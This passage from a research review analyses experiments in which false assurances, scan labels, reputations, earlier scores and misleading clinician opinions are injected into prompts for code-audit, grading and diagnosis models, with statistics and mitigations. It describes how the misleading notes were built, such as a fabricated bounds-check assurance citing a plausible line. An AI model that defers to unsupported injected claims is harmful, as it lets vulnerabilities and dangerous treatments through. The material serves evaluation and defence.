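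A more cautious model can still produce a misleading result. Suppose its recall is 0.50, its false positive rate is 0.10, and the threshold again moves by half a unit in each direction. The assurance shift is +0.19 and the alarm shift is +0.12, so the asymmetry is +0.07 even though the model defers equally to assurances and alarms. Liu and Gao acknowledge that the size of the asymmetry depends on how far a model's rates can move before they reach a ceiling. But a ceiling can only reduce a shift to zero, so it cannot explain the negative average alarm shift of −0.06 in their seven-model replication.

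Missing verdicts need a separate scoring rule. Liu and Gao count them as wrong when calculating accuracy, but as neither "safe" nor "vulnerable" when calculating the shifts. One DeepSeek model judged ten vulnerable functions correctly when given true notes but not when given false assurances. For two of the ten, it gave no verdict after the false assurance. Those two cases are pipeline failures but not evidence that the model accepted the assurance.

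### Paired tests and cancelling changes

The model judges each function once with true notes and once with false ones, so a tester can compare the two verdicts directly. The DeepSeek model judged 83 vulnerable functions under both conditions. It was correct on ten only with the true notes and on one only with the false assurance, and its verdicts on the other 72 did not change.

The exact McNemar test uses only the 11 functions whose results changed. If it made no difference whether the notes were true, each change would be equally likely to go in either direction, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as ten to one would be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2¹¹, or 0.012. A standard test of two separate groups of 83 functions with the same accuracies would give a p-value of about 0.13, because one group might have been harder than the other.

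The test cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six changed verdicts, because even five changes in the same direction give a p-value of 0.0625. Another DeepSeek model lost four of 29 functions and gained none. Its accuracy fell further, by 14 points compared with 11, but the p-value is 0.125.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out, so it helps to report the number of changes in each direction too. In the test with senior and junior authors, *Words Speak Louder Than Code* found a recall gap of less than one percentage point for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 435 vulnerable C and C++ snippets, even though 27 verdicts changed. The model flagged 12 snippets only with the junior author and 15 only with the senior one. GPT 5.2 changed about as many verdicts, 28, but 23 of them went in the same direction, which produced a gap of more than four points.

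The study interprets Claude's result as two opposing effects of nearly equal size. The counts alone don't establish this, because a model can also change its verdict when it receives the same prompt twice. The study used a temperature of 0.2, which keeps the randomness in a model's word choice low. It also ran a smaller set of 360 snippets three times to obtain confidence intervals for the recall gaps, and once more at a temperature of zero. Interpreting the 27 changes requires knowing how many verdicts change between identical runs.

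Models are not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero. Liu and Gao note that this noise affects both directions of a McNemar test equally, so it makes real effects harder to detect but does not create false ones. The noise is a bigger problem when a tester selects items by their first verdict, because of regression to the mean. If a model flags an item 60% of the time and happens to flag it in the first run, there is a 40% chance that it will not flag it in the second, even if the input stays the same. Liu and Gao abandoned an analysis of this kind after finding that prompt changes with no relevant content produced similar numbers of changed verdicts.

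### Changes that exceed random variation

Longer answers vary in wording even when their meaning stays the same, so counting changed answers doesn't work. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, compare groups of answers instead. They collect several answers to the original prompt and the same number to an altered one, then use an embedding model to measure how similar in meaning any two answers are.

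Next, they compare the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and altered answers. If the alteration had no effect, the two sets of similarities should be much the same. To see how large a difference chance could produce, they pool all the answers and repeat the calculation for many random divisions of the pool into two groups. The p-value is approximately the share of random divisions that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. This method, called a permutation test, requires no further calls to the model under test.

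A detected change is good or bad depending on whether the alteration should have mattered. Rauba and colleagues tested this with questions about treatment for heart disease risk. They made some changes that should not affect the recommendation, such as a different patient name, and others that should, such as a cholesterol level that puts the patient in a different risk category. They define two rates:

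false positive rate = irrelevant changes that altered the answers ÷ all irrelevant changes

true positive rate = relevant changes that altered the answers ÷ all relevant changes

Phi-3 had the highest true positive rate when false positives were limited to 1%, and Mistral-7B had the highest when they were limited to 5%. These rates count alterations to the prompt, whereas the error rates in the rest of this section count faulty and sound items.

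Injection tests need both false notes that the code contradicts, which should leave the verdict unchanged, and repairs to the fault in the code, which should change it. A model that ignored everything in its prompt would pass a test that used only false notes.

The permutation test can detect only differences that affect the similarity scores, and two long reports that differ in a single word, "safe" or "vulnerable", may score as nearly identical. The test also doesn't show whether the new answers are better or worse. For a pipeline that ends in a verdict, comparing the verdicts is usually simpler and more informative.

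### Errors made by a model used as scorer

When answers are free text, testers often use another model to decide whether the false content appears in them. Yang and colleagues compared their scorer's decisions on 200 search runs with the majority view of three people, and the two matched on 197. The people identified 31 answers that had adopted the false content. The scorer found 28 of these and missed three, with no false positives.

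Errors like these distort the measured rate. If θ is the true adoption rate, q₁ is the share of real adoptions that the scorer finds, and q₀ is the share of other answers that it correctly leaves out, then:

measured rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a standard correction that reverses this formula:

corrected rate = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

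In the checked sample, Yang and colleagues' scorer has a q₁ of 28/31, or about 0.90, and a q₀ of 1. If that sample were representative, correcting for the scorer's errors would raise the average adoption rate in the search test from 68% to about 75%. But the sample contains only 31 real adoptions, so q₁ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.75 to 0.97, and the corrected rate needs a wide margin of error. The confidence interval that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend accounts for uncertainty in both the test results and the check of the scorer.

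A less accurate scorer can distort the measured rates much more. With a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.7, a true rate of 20% appears as 42% and a true rate of 90% appears as 84%, so a real difference of 70 points shrinks to 42. If the scorer has the same error rates under both conditions, the difference gets smaller but keeps its direction.

That assumption can fail in an injection test, because a false input may change how a model phrases its answers as well as what it concludes. Suppose the model adopts one false input 60% of the time and a second 50% of the time. The first leads to hedged answers, so the scorer detects only 70% of its adoptions, compared with 90% for the second. In both cases, the scorer wrongly counts 5% of the other answers as adoptions. The measured rates are then 44% for the first input and 47.5% for the second, so the second wrongly appears more harmful.

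Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal like this when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. A correction that assumed the scorer had the same error rates on both models ranked the wrong one higher, with high apparent confidence. Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J, q₀ + q₁ − 1, separately for each model. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one that does no better than chance. For one scorer, J was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. In an injection test, the equivalent precaution is to have people check a sample of answers from every condition, including the conditions with true inputs.

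## Wrong conclusions handed on by an earlier reviewer

The simplest false input is a verdict without reasons, such as a note in the prompt that an earlier scan found a function safe. The model can still examine the function, but the note contains no specific claim to check against the code. A reviewer can also hand on some reasoning with the conclusion, as a doctor does with a list of possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Most models shift towards the earlier opinion in both cases, but by widely varying amounts, and a few shift away from it.

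### Code that an earlier scan marked safe or vulnerable

One test in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* used 435 pairs of C and C++ functions, with one vulnerable and one sound function in each pair. Eight models judged every function twice, once after being told that an automated scan had marked it SAFE and once after being told that the scan had marked it VULNERABLE. Since every function received both labels, the labels carried no information about the code. The table gives recall and then the false positive rate for three of the models, in percent.

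| Model | No label | SAFE | VULNERABLE | Gaps between the two labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 52.2 / 49.4 | 28.3 / 23.0 | 69.2 / 67.6 | +40.9 / +44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 / 63.5 | 61.2 / 51.3 | 89.2 / 83.7 | +28.1 / +32.4 |
| GPT 5.2 | 90.1 / 86.0 | 90.3 / 88.5 | 81.1 / 77.7 | −9.3 / −10.9 |

Llama 3.3 and Claude flagged far more code after a VULNERABLE label than after a SAFE label, while GPT 5.2 flagged less. GPT 5.2's recall was almost the same with a SAFE label as with no label, so the gap in its recall between the two labels comes from the nine-point drop after VULNERABLE. Each model shifted in the same direction on Java code as on Python code. The researchers could not explain why some models flag less code after a VULNERABLE label.

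The wording of the label also matters. In a milder version, the prompt stated only that the code had passed, or had not passed, pre-merge security checks. Among five models that followed the labels, the reassuring version then changed recall by an average of 4 points instead of 11, while the alarming version still changed it by about 8. Mistral Small 3 had lower recall after VULNERABLE than after SAFE, but its recall was 22 points higher after "did not pass" than after "passed". A test with a single wording would therefore have classed Mistral as a model that either follows earlier verdicts or resists them, depending on the wording used.

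Two of the researchers sorted the 14 most common classes of flaw into those that a model can recognise from a familiar pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice, and those that require following values through the function, such as division by zero. The explicit labels changed recall by an average of 12.6 points for the first group and 19.7 points for the second. The researchers suggest that models are less certain about the second group, so a label changes the verdict more easily.

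### More flags without better judgement

Across 48 combinations of model, cue and wording in the study, each extra percentage point of recall came with an average increase of 0.99 percentage points in the false-positive rate. Half the functions were faulty, so precision stayed close to 50% throughout.

In a real codebase, where faults are rarer, the extra false alarms caused by the label would outweigh the extra faults found. Suppose 20 of 1,000 functions are faulty and Llama 3.3 is given the label VULNERABLE with all 1,000. At the rates in the table, it would find about 3 more faulty functions than without the label and wrongly flag about 178 more sound ones.

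The result is good evidence that the labels did not help models tell faulty code from sound code. It is weaker evidence that the labels did not harm that ability, because the models had little of it to begin with. Without a label, d′, the signal detection measure of discrimination, is only about 0.07 for Llama 3.3 and 0.27 for Claude. A model guessing at random would also show recall and false positives rising together, with precision fixed at 50%. The same labels might affect a model differently if it could reliably distinguish the faulty and sound code in each pair.

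Recall can also overstate how many flaws a model found, because it counts a vulnerable function as detected even if the model reports the wrong flaw. The researchers examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 judged vulnerable when the prompt named a senior security engineer as the author, but safe when the prompt was neutral or named a junior developer. All nine count as correct detections. GPT identified the real flaw in two, was partly right in two more, and was clearly wrong in five. In one function, a file with duplicate attribute names could crash the program, but GPT reported a pointer problem that did not exist. These cases show why a test should record the reported flaw as well as the verdict, though nine cases from one model are too few to estimate a rate, and the prompt limited explanations to ten words.

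### Reputation and the wording of the task

A code author's reputation can influence a model as much as an explicit verdict, even when the reputation is unrelated to security. One prompt attributed the code to a long-standing contributor known for making programs faster, and another to a newcomer whose previous contribution had been rejected as inefficient. Llama 3.3 found 39% of the vulnerabilities with the first prompt and 85% with the second, a wider gap than the scan labels produced.

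Task phrasing had the most consistent effect, shifting all eight models in the expected direction. When the prompt mentioned that correctly identifying safe code avoids delays, recall on the C and C++ functions fell by an average of 25 points. A warning that a missed vulnerability could lead to a security breach left recall almost unchanged, perhaps because models already associate the task with that risk. Asking for violations of secure coding guidelines raised recall by 16 points. A tester who changes the task description along with the injected verdict could easily mistake one effect for the other.

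### Earlier scores and labels

Some pipelines return a rejected text for revision, then show the grader the text's previous score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, imitated this with 20 unchanged texts. They told eight models that each text was a revision and gave them a random earlier score below the pass mark of 4 out of 5. Seven of the eight gave lower scores than they did without this information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores the most, by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Scores for code reviews fell by 0.05 on average, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, factual answers and creative writing.

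The prompt also included an attempt number, so the effect may not come from the score alone. The experiment included no high earlier scores, so it cannot show whether an undeserved high score raises later ones.

A second experiment used labels from a working system that sorts marketing messages into compliant, drifting and prohibited. A small Llama model had classified 222 messages wrongly. GPT-4.1 classified 21.6% of these correctly when it did not see the Llama model's label, and 11.3% when it did. For another 219 messages, which the Llama model had classified correctly, the researchers supplied a wrong label chosen at random. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and it switched to the supplied label on 17 of the 167 messages it had otherwise judged correctly.

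The natural errors had more influence than the random ones. Seeing the label raised GPT-4.1's agreement with it by 15.8 percentage points for the Llama model's own mistakes and by 7.3 points for the random labels. The two groups contain different messages, and those the Llama model mislabeled are probably harder, which may explain some of the difference. Still, there is reason to suspect that tests with random wrong labels underestimate the harm from real ones, which tend to be more plausible.

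Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two fixes, a warning to disregard earlier evaluations and a request for step-by-step analysis. The warning removed the average loss of accuracy from random labels, although GPT-4.1 still switched to the wrong label on 7 of 163 messages. Even with the warning, the label reduced corrections of the Llama model's real mistakes from 29.7% to 22.5%. In a separate test on one summary, the warning did not help, and the request for step-by-step analysis increased the drop in score from 0.43 to 0.63.

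If the grader does not need the earlier score, removing it from the prompt avoids the problem. Liu and Gao describe a related experiment, ALIBI, in which code comments contained fabricated safety claims. Separating the code from comments that the model could not verify protected the model better than telling it to distrust them.

### A doctor's list of diagnoses

An expert's opinion may contain information that the model lacks, so removing it has a cost. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the benefit and the harm together. They took 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and removed the published discussion of each. Eight models, run in 21 settings with different amounts of reasoning, then listed three to seven possible diagnoses and recommended next steps. Each setting produced 20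 answers per case in each of three conditions:

- The model saw only the case.
- It also saw an expert's list of diagnoses, which included the correct one, and the tests that had led to it.
- It saw a misleading version, from which the researchers had deleted the correct diagnosis. They had also replaced the tests with poor suggestions that an inexperienced doctor might make.

The prompt told the model to analyse the case independently and not to imitate the clinician.

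Expert input raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with a significant gain in all 21 settings. Misleading input lowered it by an average of 5.4 points, with a statistically significant drop in 14 settings. The effects varied widely across settings. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points with misleading input, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting lost nothing. Gemini also had the smallest gain from expert input, 9.2 points, and a version of Qwen3 without reasoning had the largest, 44.2.

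More reasoning reduced the harm in some model families. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 points to 3.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 1.6 to 4.9 points, with no consistent relation to how much it reasoned.

The researchers also ran the test with real doctors' opinions, using 92 diagnosis lists that 28 clinicians had written for six other cases. In 25 of the lists, the clinician had missed the correct diagnosis. The results were similar, but this test used only GPT-4o, one of the most easily influenced models in the main experiment.

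### How much of the gain is copying

The 20.4-point gain and the 5.4-point loss are not directly comparable. The expert's list contained the answer, so a model could include the correct diagnosis every time just by copying the list. GPT-5 without reasoning was right in 75.5% of answers on its own, so copying could have added 24.5 points without any better understanding of the case. The misleading list only left out the correct diagnosis, so copying from it would do harm only if the copied items displaced the correct one. The 5.4-point loss therefore probably understates the effect of a doctor who insists on a wrong diagnosis.

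The models repeated much of the expert's input. The share of answers with at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%, and the share with at least three of the expert's next steps rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. In every setting, the models were also more likely to rank the correct diagnosis first when given expert input, which is harder to achieve by copying a list. But the tests given alongside the list had been chosen on the way to the correct diagnosis and may have pointed towards it.

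Lopez and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate better reasoning from copying. Comparing how often a model takes the correct diagnosis from the expert's list with how often it takes the wrong ones would partly separate them, because a model that copied indiscriminately would take both equally often.

### Harmful next steps and two repairs

Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps as potentially harmful, from mild harm to death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal steps in at least one of its 20 answers, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high setting repeated 11%. Clinicians rated only 27 steps as potentially fatal, so each accounts for almost four percentage points.

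The clinician's input did not cause all of the repeated steps. Gemini recommended 39% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, but misleading input raised its overlap with the harmful steps by at most about half a percentage point, so it would probably have recommended most of them anyway. By contrast, GPT-4o's overlap rose by 34 points.

The first repair keeps only the recommendations that appear in more than half of the 20 answers. Averaged over all settings, this reduced the share of harmful steps repeated, from 32.1% to 5.3% for potentially fatal steps and from 54.6% to 23.0% for moderately harmful ones. The same rule kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and discarded 20.5%.

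Part of this improvement comes from how the researchers counted. If a model has a 10% chance of recommending a step in each answer, the step has an 88% chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers. A doctor who reads one answer would see it only 10% of the time, which is a fairer baseline. The filter would almost always remove such a step. But if the chance is 60%, the filter would keep the step about 76% of the time, which is worse than reading a single answer. Filtering therefore helps with occasional mistakes but makes consistent ones more likely. GPT-4o still repeated 30% of the potentially fatal steps after filtering.

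The second repair adds a statement that the clinician is not confident in the reasoning. The researchers tested this statement, a description of the clinician as inexperienced, and both together on three models. Misleading input had reduced GPT-5's rate of including the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and all three prompts closed the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 included the correct diagnosis in 70.5% of answers when it saw only the case, 67.3% with the misleading input, and 73.0% when the uncertainty statement was added. The models had repeated 24.2% of moderately harmful steps in most of their answers, and the prompts cut this to 1.2%. The prompts did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps. It repeated 41% of them at least once without the prompts and 37% to 52% with them, depending on the prompt.

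None of the prompts removed the benefit of expert input. This matters in practice because a mistaken doctor often feels confident, so a pipeline would have to add the statement to every opinion, right or wrong. The result is also mild evidence that the benefit does not come entirely from copying. If the statement had only made the models copy less, the benefit should have shrunk along with the loss.

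### Invented findings instead of opinions

A false medical finding differs from a false opinion because a model that cannot examine the patient has to take findings as given. Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, built a benchmark of 1,050 cases in which findings arrive one at a time. After each finding, the model either waits or ends the case by choosing one of ten diagnoses. For 318 of the cases, the researchers wrote two versions of an invented finding, one weakly favouring a wrong diagnosis and the other strongly favouring the same one.

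In one case, a man with hearing loss had a ball of fungus in his middle ear. The invented finding was a pressure test result that suggested trapped fluid, a plausible cause of the hearing loss until a tissue examination showed the fungus. Three models checked that the original decisive finding still identified the correct diagnosis in each altered case.

When the invented finding came early, the strong version lowered diagnostic accuracy by 1.0 to 26.7 percentage points more than the weak version across nine models. Both versions were misleading, so these differences exclude any harm that the weak version also did. Qwen3-8B had the smallest difference, but this doesn't show that it resisted the finding, because it answered before it had enough evidence in 99% of the benchmark's cases and its accuracy had little room to fall.

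A model can reasonably move somewhat towards the wrong diagnosis here, since the finding would support it if it were true. The mistake is to keep giving that diagnosis extra probability after decisive evidence arrives. After seeing every finding in the case, the models still gave the wrong diagnosis a probability 4 to 13 points higher with the strong version than with the weak one. When the invented finding came after the decisive one, the strong version made models 4 to 18 points less likely to rank the correct diagnosis first.

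Feng and colleagues' fix, EVD-Harness, separates proposing a diagnosis from submitting it. The model receives reference notes on how to distinguish similar diseases. When it proposes a diagnosis, a second call to the same model reviews the proposal and must quote supporting passages from the patient's record. A program then checks that the quotations are exact. If the proposal fails, the system waits for more findings. When the misleading evidence was strong, Qwen3.8-27B submitted the favoured wrong diagnosis before corrective evidence arrived in 11.0% of cases with EVD-Harness, down from 54.4% without it. Claude Opus 4.8's rate fell from 27.4% to 6.9%, and three other models also improved.

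The quotation check cannot detect an invented finding, because the finding is in the record and the model can quote it exactly. The improvement more likely comes from the reference notes and the reviewer, which make the system wait until later findings contradict the false one. That protection would be weaker in a pipeline that receives no further evidence.

### When it is reasonable to follow an earlier opinion

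Ignoring every earlier opinion would waste the true ones. Bayes' rule gives the weight that an opinion deserves. For a label on code:

odds of a fault after the label = odds before × P(label if faulty) ÷ P(label if sound)

Suppose a scanner labels 80% of faulty functions and 20% of sound ones VULNERABLE. The label then multiplies the odds of a fault by four. A model that has read a function and estimates a 20% chance of a fault (odds of 1 to 4) should raise its estimate to 50% when it sees the label. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule in this way to judge sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, but notes that in ordinary conversation the model's initial confidence and the source's reliability are usually unknown.

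*Words Speak Louder Than Code* accepts that an alarming scan label might justify a closer look, but argues that a closer look at sound code would find nothing, so the false positive rate should not rise. That is true only if the reviewer can then tell whether the code is sound. The models could barely distinguish the faulty functions from the sound ones, so a trustworthy alarm should raise both their true and false positive rates. The labels also had a larger effect on flaws that require reasoning, as one would expect from a sensible reviewer, who relies more on other people's opinions when unsure.

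The experiment shows that unsupported labels change verdicts, but a model that saw one function with one label could not have detected that the label was unsupported. To test whether models rely too heavily on a scanner, a tester could state the scanner's error rates in the prompt and compare the models' responses with the formula.

An earlier reviewer's opinion deserves less weight if that reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model, because their agreement is then weaker evidence than their separate accuracies suggest. GPT-4.1 and the small Llama model seem to share mistakes in the message-sorting experiment. On the 222 messages that the Llama model had got wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the same wrong label 65.8% of the time without having seen the Llama model's answer. These matches account for about 84% of GPT-4.1's own errors.

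A model's results can improve after it defers even if its reasoning does not. *BASIL* (2025) compares models' probability estimates with those that Bayes' rule prescribes. Sycophancy adds to the error when a model already reacts too strongly to evidence, but if the model reacts too weakly, sycophancy can accidentally push its estimate towards the correct probability and hide the original fault.

Making models more resistant can also make them harder to correct. Lopez and colleagues tested this by asking each model to choose one diagnosis and then having a clinician argue for another. GPT-4o accepted the correct diagnosis every time it had been wrong, but it also accepted a plausible wrong diagnosis in 97% of the cases where it had been right, so the clinician could learn almost nothing from its agreement. The effect of giving reasons varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct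 diagnosis 46% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 17% of the time when the clinician only named the alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 43% of the time when given reasons and 74% of the time when not.

With more reasoning, GPT-5 kept its correct diagnoses 94% of the time, up from 54%, but accepted corrections only 26% of the time, down from 86%. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* similarly reports that models became less responsive to context in general after attempts to reduce sycophancy without first specifying how much deference is appropriate.

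Reasoning saved about 40 of every 100 correct GPT-5 diagnoses that a clinician wrongly challenged, but lost about 60 of every 100 possible corrections. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, reasoning helps only when clinicians wrongly challenge a correct model more than 1.5 times as often as they rightly challenge a mistaken one. This estimate does not account for the greater accuracy of GPT-5's first answers with more reasoning, which leaves fewer mistakes to correct.

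## False assurances and false alarms from a program analyser

Liu and Gao injected refutable claims about particular lines of code, which give a model something specific to check, unlike a label such as SAFE. They took 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public dataset in which each vulnerable function comes with its repaired version. Eleven model configurations from four Chinese companies carried out 16,572 audits, each a judgement of one function.

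The main results come from a study set of 187 pairs. The other 729 pairs form three separate sets, which the researchers used mostly to test ways of reducing deference. On the study set, they tested six conditions that differed only in the notes.

| Notes in the prompt | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes from the analyser | 374 |
| Only true notes about operations that the repair affected | 189 |
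| Only true notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances, on vulnerable versions | 83 |
| False alarms, on repaired versions | 97 |

The false notes cover fewer functions because the researchers could build them only where the analyser had reported something suitable. They used the changed lines in each repair to decide which notes were relevant, but never showed the models those changes.

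### A bounds check with one side missing

In the vulnerable version of the GPAC function described earlier, line 11 checks whether pps_id is above 255, and line 12 returns an error if it is. A negative value passes this check, and the program then accesses memory outside the table that pps_id indexes. *CVE-2021-30022*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a crash with the same cause in a related GPAC function.

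To create the false assurance, the researchers replaced the analyser's true warning about negative values with a guarantee that the code checks "pps_id >= 0" before the access, citing line 12. Line 12 only returns an error. The citation looks plausible because the line belongs to a real check, but that check doesn't cover negative values.

The repaired version also rejects negative values. To create a false alarm, the researchers restored a warning that the repair had made obsolete and deleted the true note that contradicted it. In this example, the warning would be that nothing stops pps_id from being negative. If a repair had not removed a suitable warning, they picked a real check and added a false note that the check did not protect the operation.

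A model can refute the alarm by finding the test for negative values in line 11, but to refute the assurance it has to notice that there is no such test.

### True notes barely helped

Adding all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 percentage points in each of the two configurations tested. For deepseek-chat, the 95% confidence interval runs from −3 to +7 points.

A preliminary experiment suggests that this is because notes about program structure gave the model little information it lacked. Liu and Gao broke deepseek-chat's reasoning about short Python programs into 1,257 claims, and none of the 337 claims about program structure was wrong. In a trial with 30 pairs of C and C++ functions, presenting the notes as a checklist made the model less accurate. It judged both functions correctly in only 5 or 6 pairs, compared with 10 without notes, because it declared more functions safe after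 working through the list.

### The effect of false notes

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for the first four configurations, with true notes and then with false notes about the same operations.

| Configuration | Vulnerable functions, true notes → false assurance | Repaired functions, true notes → false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75 → 64 | 67 → 79 |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87 → 90 | 37 → 55 |
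| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97 → 83 | 29 → 32 |
| qwen-plus | 88 → 87 | 31 → 39 |

False assurances significantly reduced deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerabilities. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro was slightly larger but not statistically significant, because it was measured on only 29 functions. The other two configurations flagged most functions whatever the notes contained.

False alarms did not lower accuracy for any of the four models, and they raised it significantly for deepseek-chat and deepseek-flash. Both models judged repaired functions at least as well with relevant true notes as with none, so the true notes had not been lowering their accuracy. Liu and Gao attribute the improvement to the alarm directing the model to the flagged operation, where it finds the check and judges the function safe.

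The harm from false assurances is harder to interpret, because each one also replaced a true warning. Relevant true notes raised deepseek-chat's detection of vulnerable functions by about 6 points over no notes. That gain was not significant, but losing it could account for roughly half of the 11-point drop. In a later trial, the researchers deleted all assurances from the prompt, including the false ones, and detection did not recover. The loss of the warnings may therefore have contributed as much to the missed vulnerabilities as the false assurances did, although an operation listed without any warning may also look safe to the model.

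### Replication on seven new models

Liu and Gao devised their asymmetry measure after seeing the results from these four configurations. The measure compares how far each kind of false note moves verdicts towards its own claim. To test it fairly, they fixed the hypothesis, the models and the analysis before running seven new models. They kept this registration private until they had collected the data, so no outside party can confirm its date.

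The replication confirmed the hypothesis. The mean asymmetry was +0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from +0.10 to +0.24, and it was positive for six of the seven models. Compared with true notes, false assurances lowered detection by 19 points for both glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations.

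A general change in how readily the model flags code would not produce this pattern. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, bare labels moved recall and the false positive rate by nearly equal amounts, so their asymmetry would be close to zero.

The asymmetry combines two effects, whose relative sizes varied. The average assurance shift was +0.03 in the first four configurations and +0.11 in the seven new models. The average alarm shift was −0.10 and then −0.06, so in both groups a false alarm made a "vulnerable" verdict less likely. The replication is therefore good evidence that models respond differently to the two kinds of note, but weaker evidence about how much harm a false assurance does. The researchers did not run the new models without notes, so it is unclear how much of their losses came from the missing warnings.

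Kimi-k2.6 was the exception among the new models. It cleared only 22% of repaired functions even with true notes, and neither kind of false note affected its verdicts. It also gave no verdict in 24 of its 369 answers.

On the study set, qwen-plus also seemed unaffected by false assurances, while deepseek-chat's detection fell by 11 points. This difference may have been mostly chance. On 300 pairs that Liu and Gao tested later, false assurances significantly lowered qwen-plus's detection, from 89% to 78%. Deepseek-chat's detection fell by 9 points and then 6 on later sets, and neither drop was significant. When Liu and Gao combined the sets, in an analysis they had not planned, the loss was 8 points for both models.

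### Does an alarm start a search?

Liu and Gao suggest that a model searches for a check when warned that it is missing, but may stop searching when assured that it exists. If so, models should dispute false alarms more often than false assurances. The researchers counted disputes using a rule that matches wording such as "inaccurate" or "false positive" in the answers.

| Configuration | False alarms disputed | False assurances disputed |
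|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 80% | 28% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 49% | 14% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 26% | 7% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 75% | 39% |
| kimi-k3 | 61% | 24% |
| qwen-plus | 36% | 45% |

The rule misses at least a quarter of disputes, so the true rates are higher. Two language models labelled a sample of the answers, which gave estimated rejection rates of 70 to 81% for false alarms and 43 to 50% for false assurances. One of the researchers labelled 20 of these answers and agreed with both models on every one.

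On the study set, qwen-plus fits the explanation, since false assurances did not mislead it and it disputed them more often than false alarms. It fits less well on the later set, where it again disputed false assurances in about 40% of its answers but its detection fell by 11 points, so disputing them often is evidently not enough to protect a model.

A low dispute rate can mean either that a model doesn't check assurances or that it can't refute them. To find out which, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to check every claim against the code in a separate call, without judging the function.

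| Type of claim | Claims | Refuted by the model |
|---|---|---|
| False assurance | 251 | 76% |
| True assurance | 203 | 2% |
| False alarm | 428 | 79% |
| True warning | 488 | 45% |

The model could refute most false assurances when asked, which suggests that it often hadn't checked them during the audits. Another trial supports this, because the false assurances misled the model just as much when the researchers printed the source text of each cited line beside the note.

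### Is an absence harder to establish?

An alternative explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms. One line of code can disprove a claim that a check is missing, but disproving a claim that a check exists requires showing that it appears nowhere in the code.

Language models have trouble noticing when text is missing. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and an edited copy and asked which parts were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 69.6% on a measure that combines recall and precision. When the researchers inserted lines instead of removing them, the three models they tried each scored at least 86%.

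Newer work on medical notes found a similar gap. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had judge models score two versions of a note against the consultation transcript, one sound and one with a single error. The judges scored the faulty version lower 79 to 94% of the time when the error was added or altered content, but only 50 to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Ties counted as half, and guessing would give 50%.

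Some details of Liu and Gao's checking test favour this explanation. The model refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms overall, but its success varied widely between types of false alarm. It refuted 93% of the warnings that the researchers had restored from before the repair, and every false note that a relevant check did not work. It refuted only 70% of false notes about checks elsewhere in the function, and these must have made up more than half of the false alarms to bring the average down to 79%. The false assurances all concerned operations that the repair affected, so it is fairer to compare their 76% with the rates of at least 93% for the first two types of false alarm.

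The gap is similar when the results are counted by function. In the 57 pairs with both kinds of false note, the model refuted every false assurance for 36 of the vulnerable functions and every false alarm for 48 of the repaired ones.

The instructions for verifying claims also gave the model a hint. Their example of a refuted claim cited a line that does not contain the claimed check, and the researchers had built the false assurances in the same way. The model might have refuted fewer of them without that example.

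But the model also rejected 45% of true warnings, compared with only 2% of true assurances. If rejecting a false claim counts as a hit and rejecting a true one as a false positive, d′ is about 2.8 for assurances and 0.9 for warnings. When asked, the model was much better at telling true from false among assurances than among warnings. It rejected many false alarms partly because it was sceptical of warnings in general.

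The test is fairly strong evidence that deepseek-chat often fails to check assurances it could refute, but it doesn't rule out that false assurances and false alarms differ in how hard they are to refute. Liu and Gao acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate these explanations, because whether a claim is an assurance or an alarm determines whether refuting it means finding a check in the code or establishing that there is none. A new test could break this link with claims about freed memory. A model could refute a false assurance that the code never frees some memory before using it by finding the line that frees it too early. To refute the opposite false alarm, it would have to establish that no such line exists.

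### Two kinds of repair

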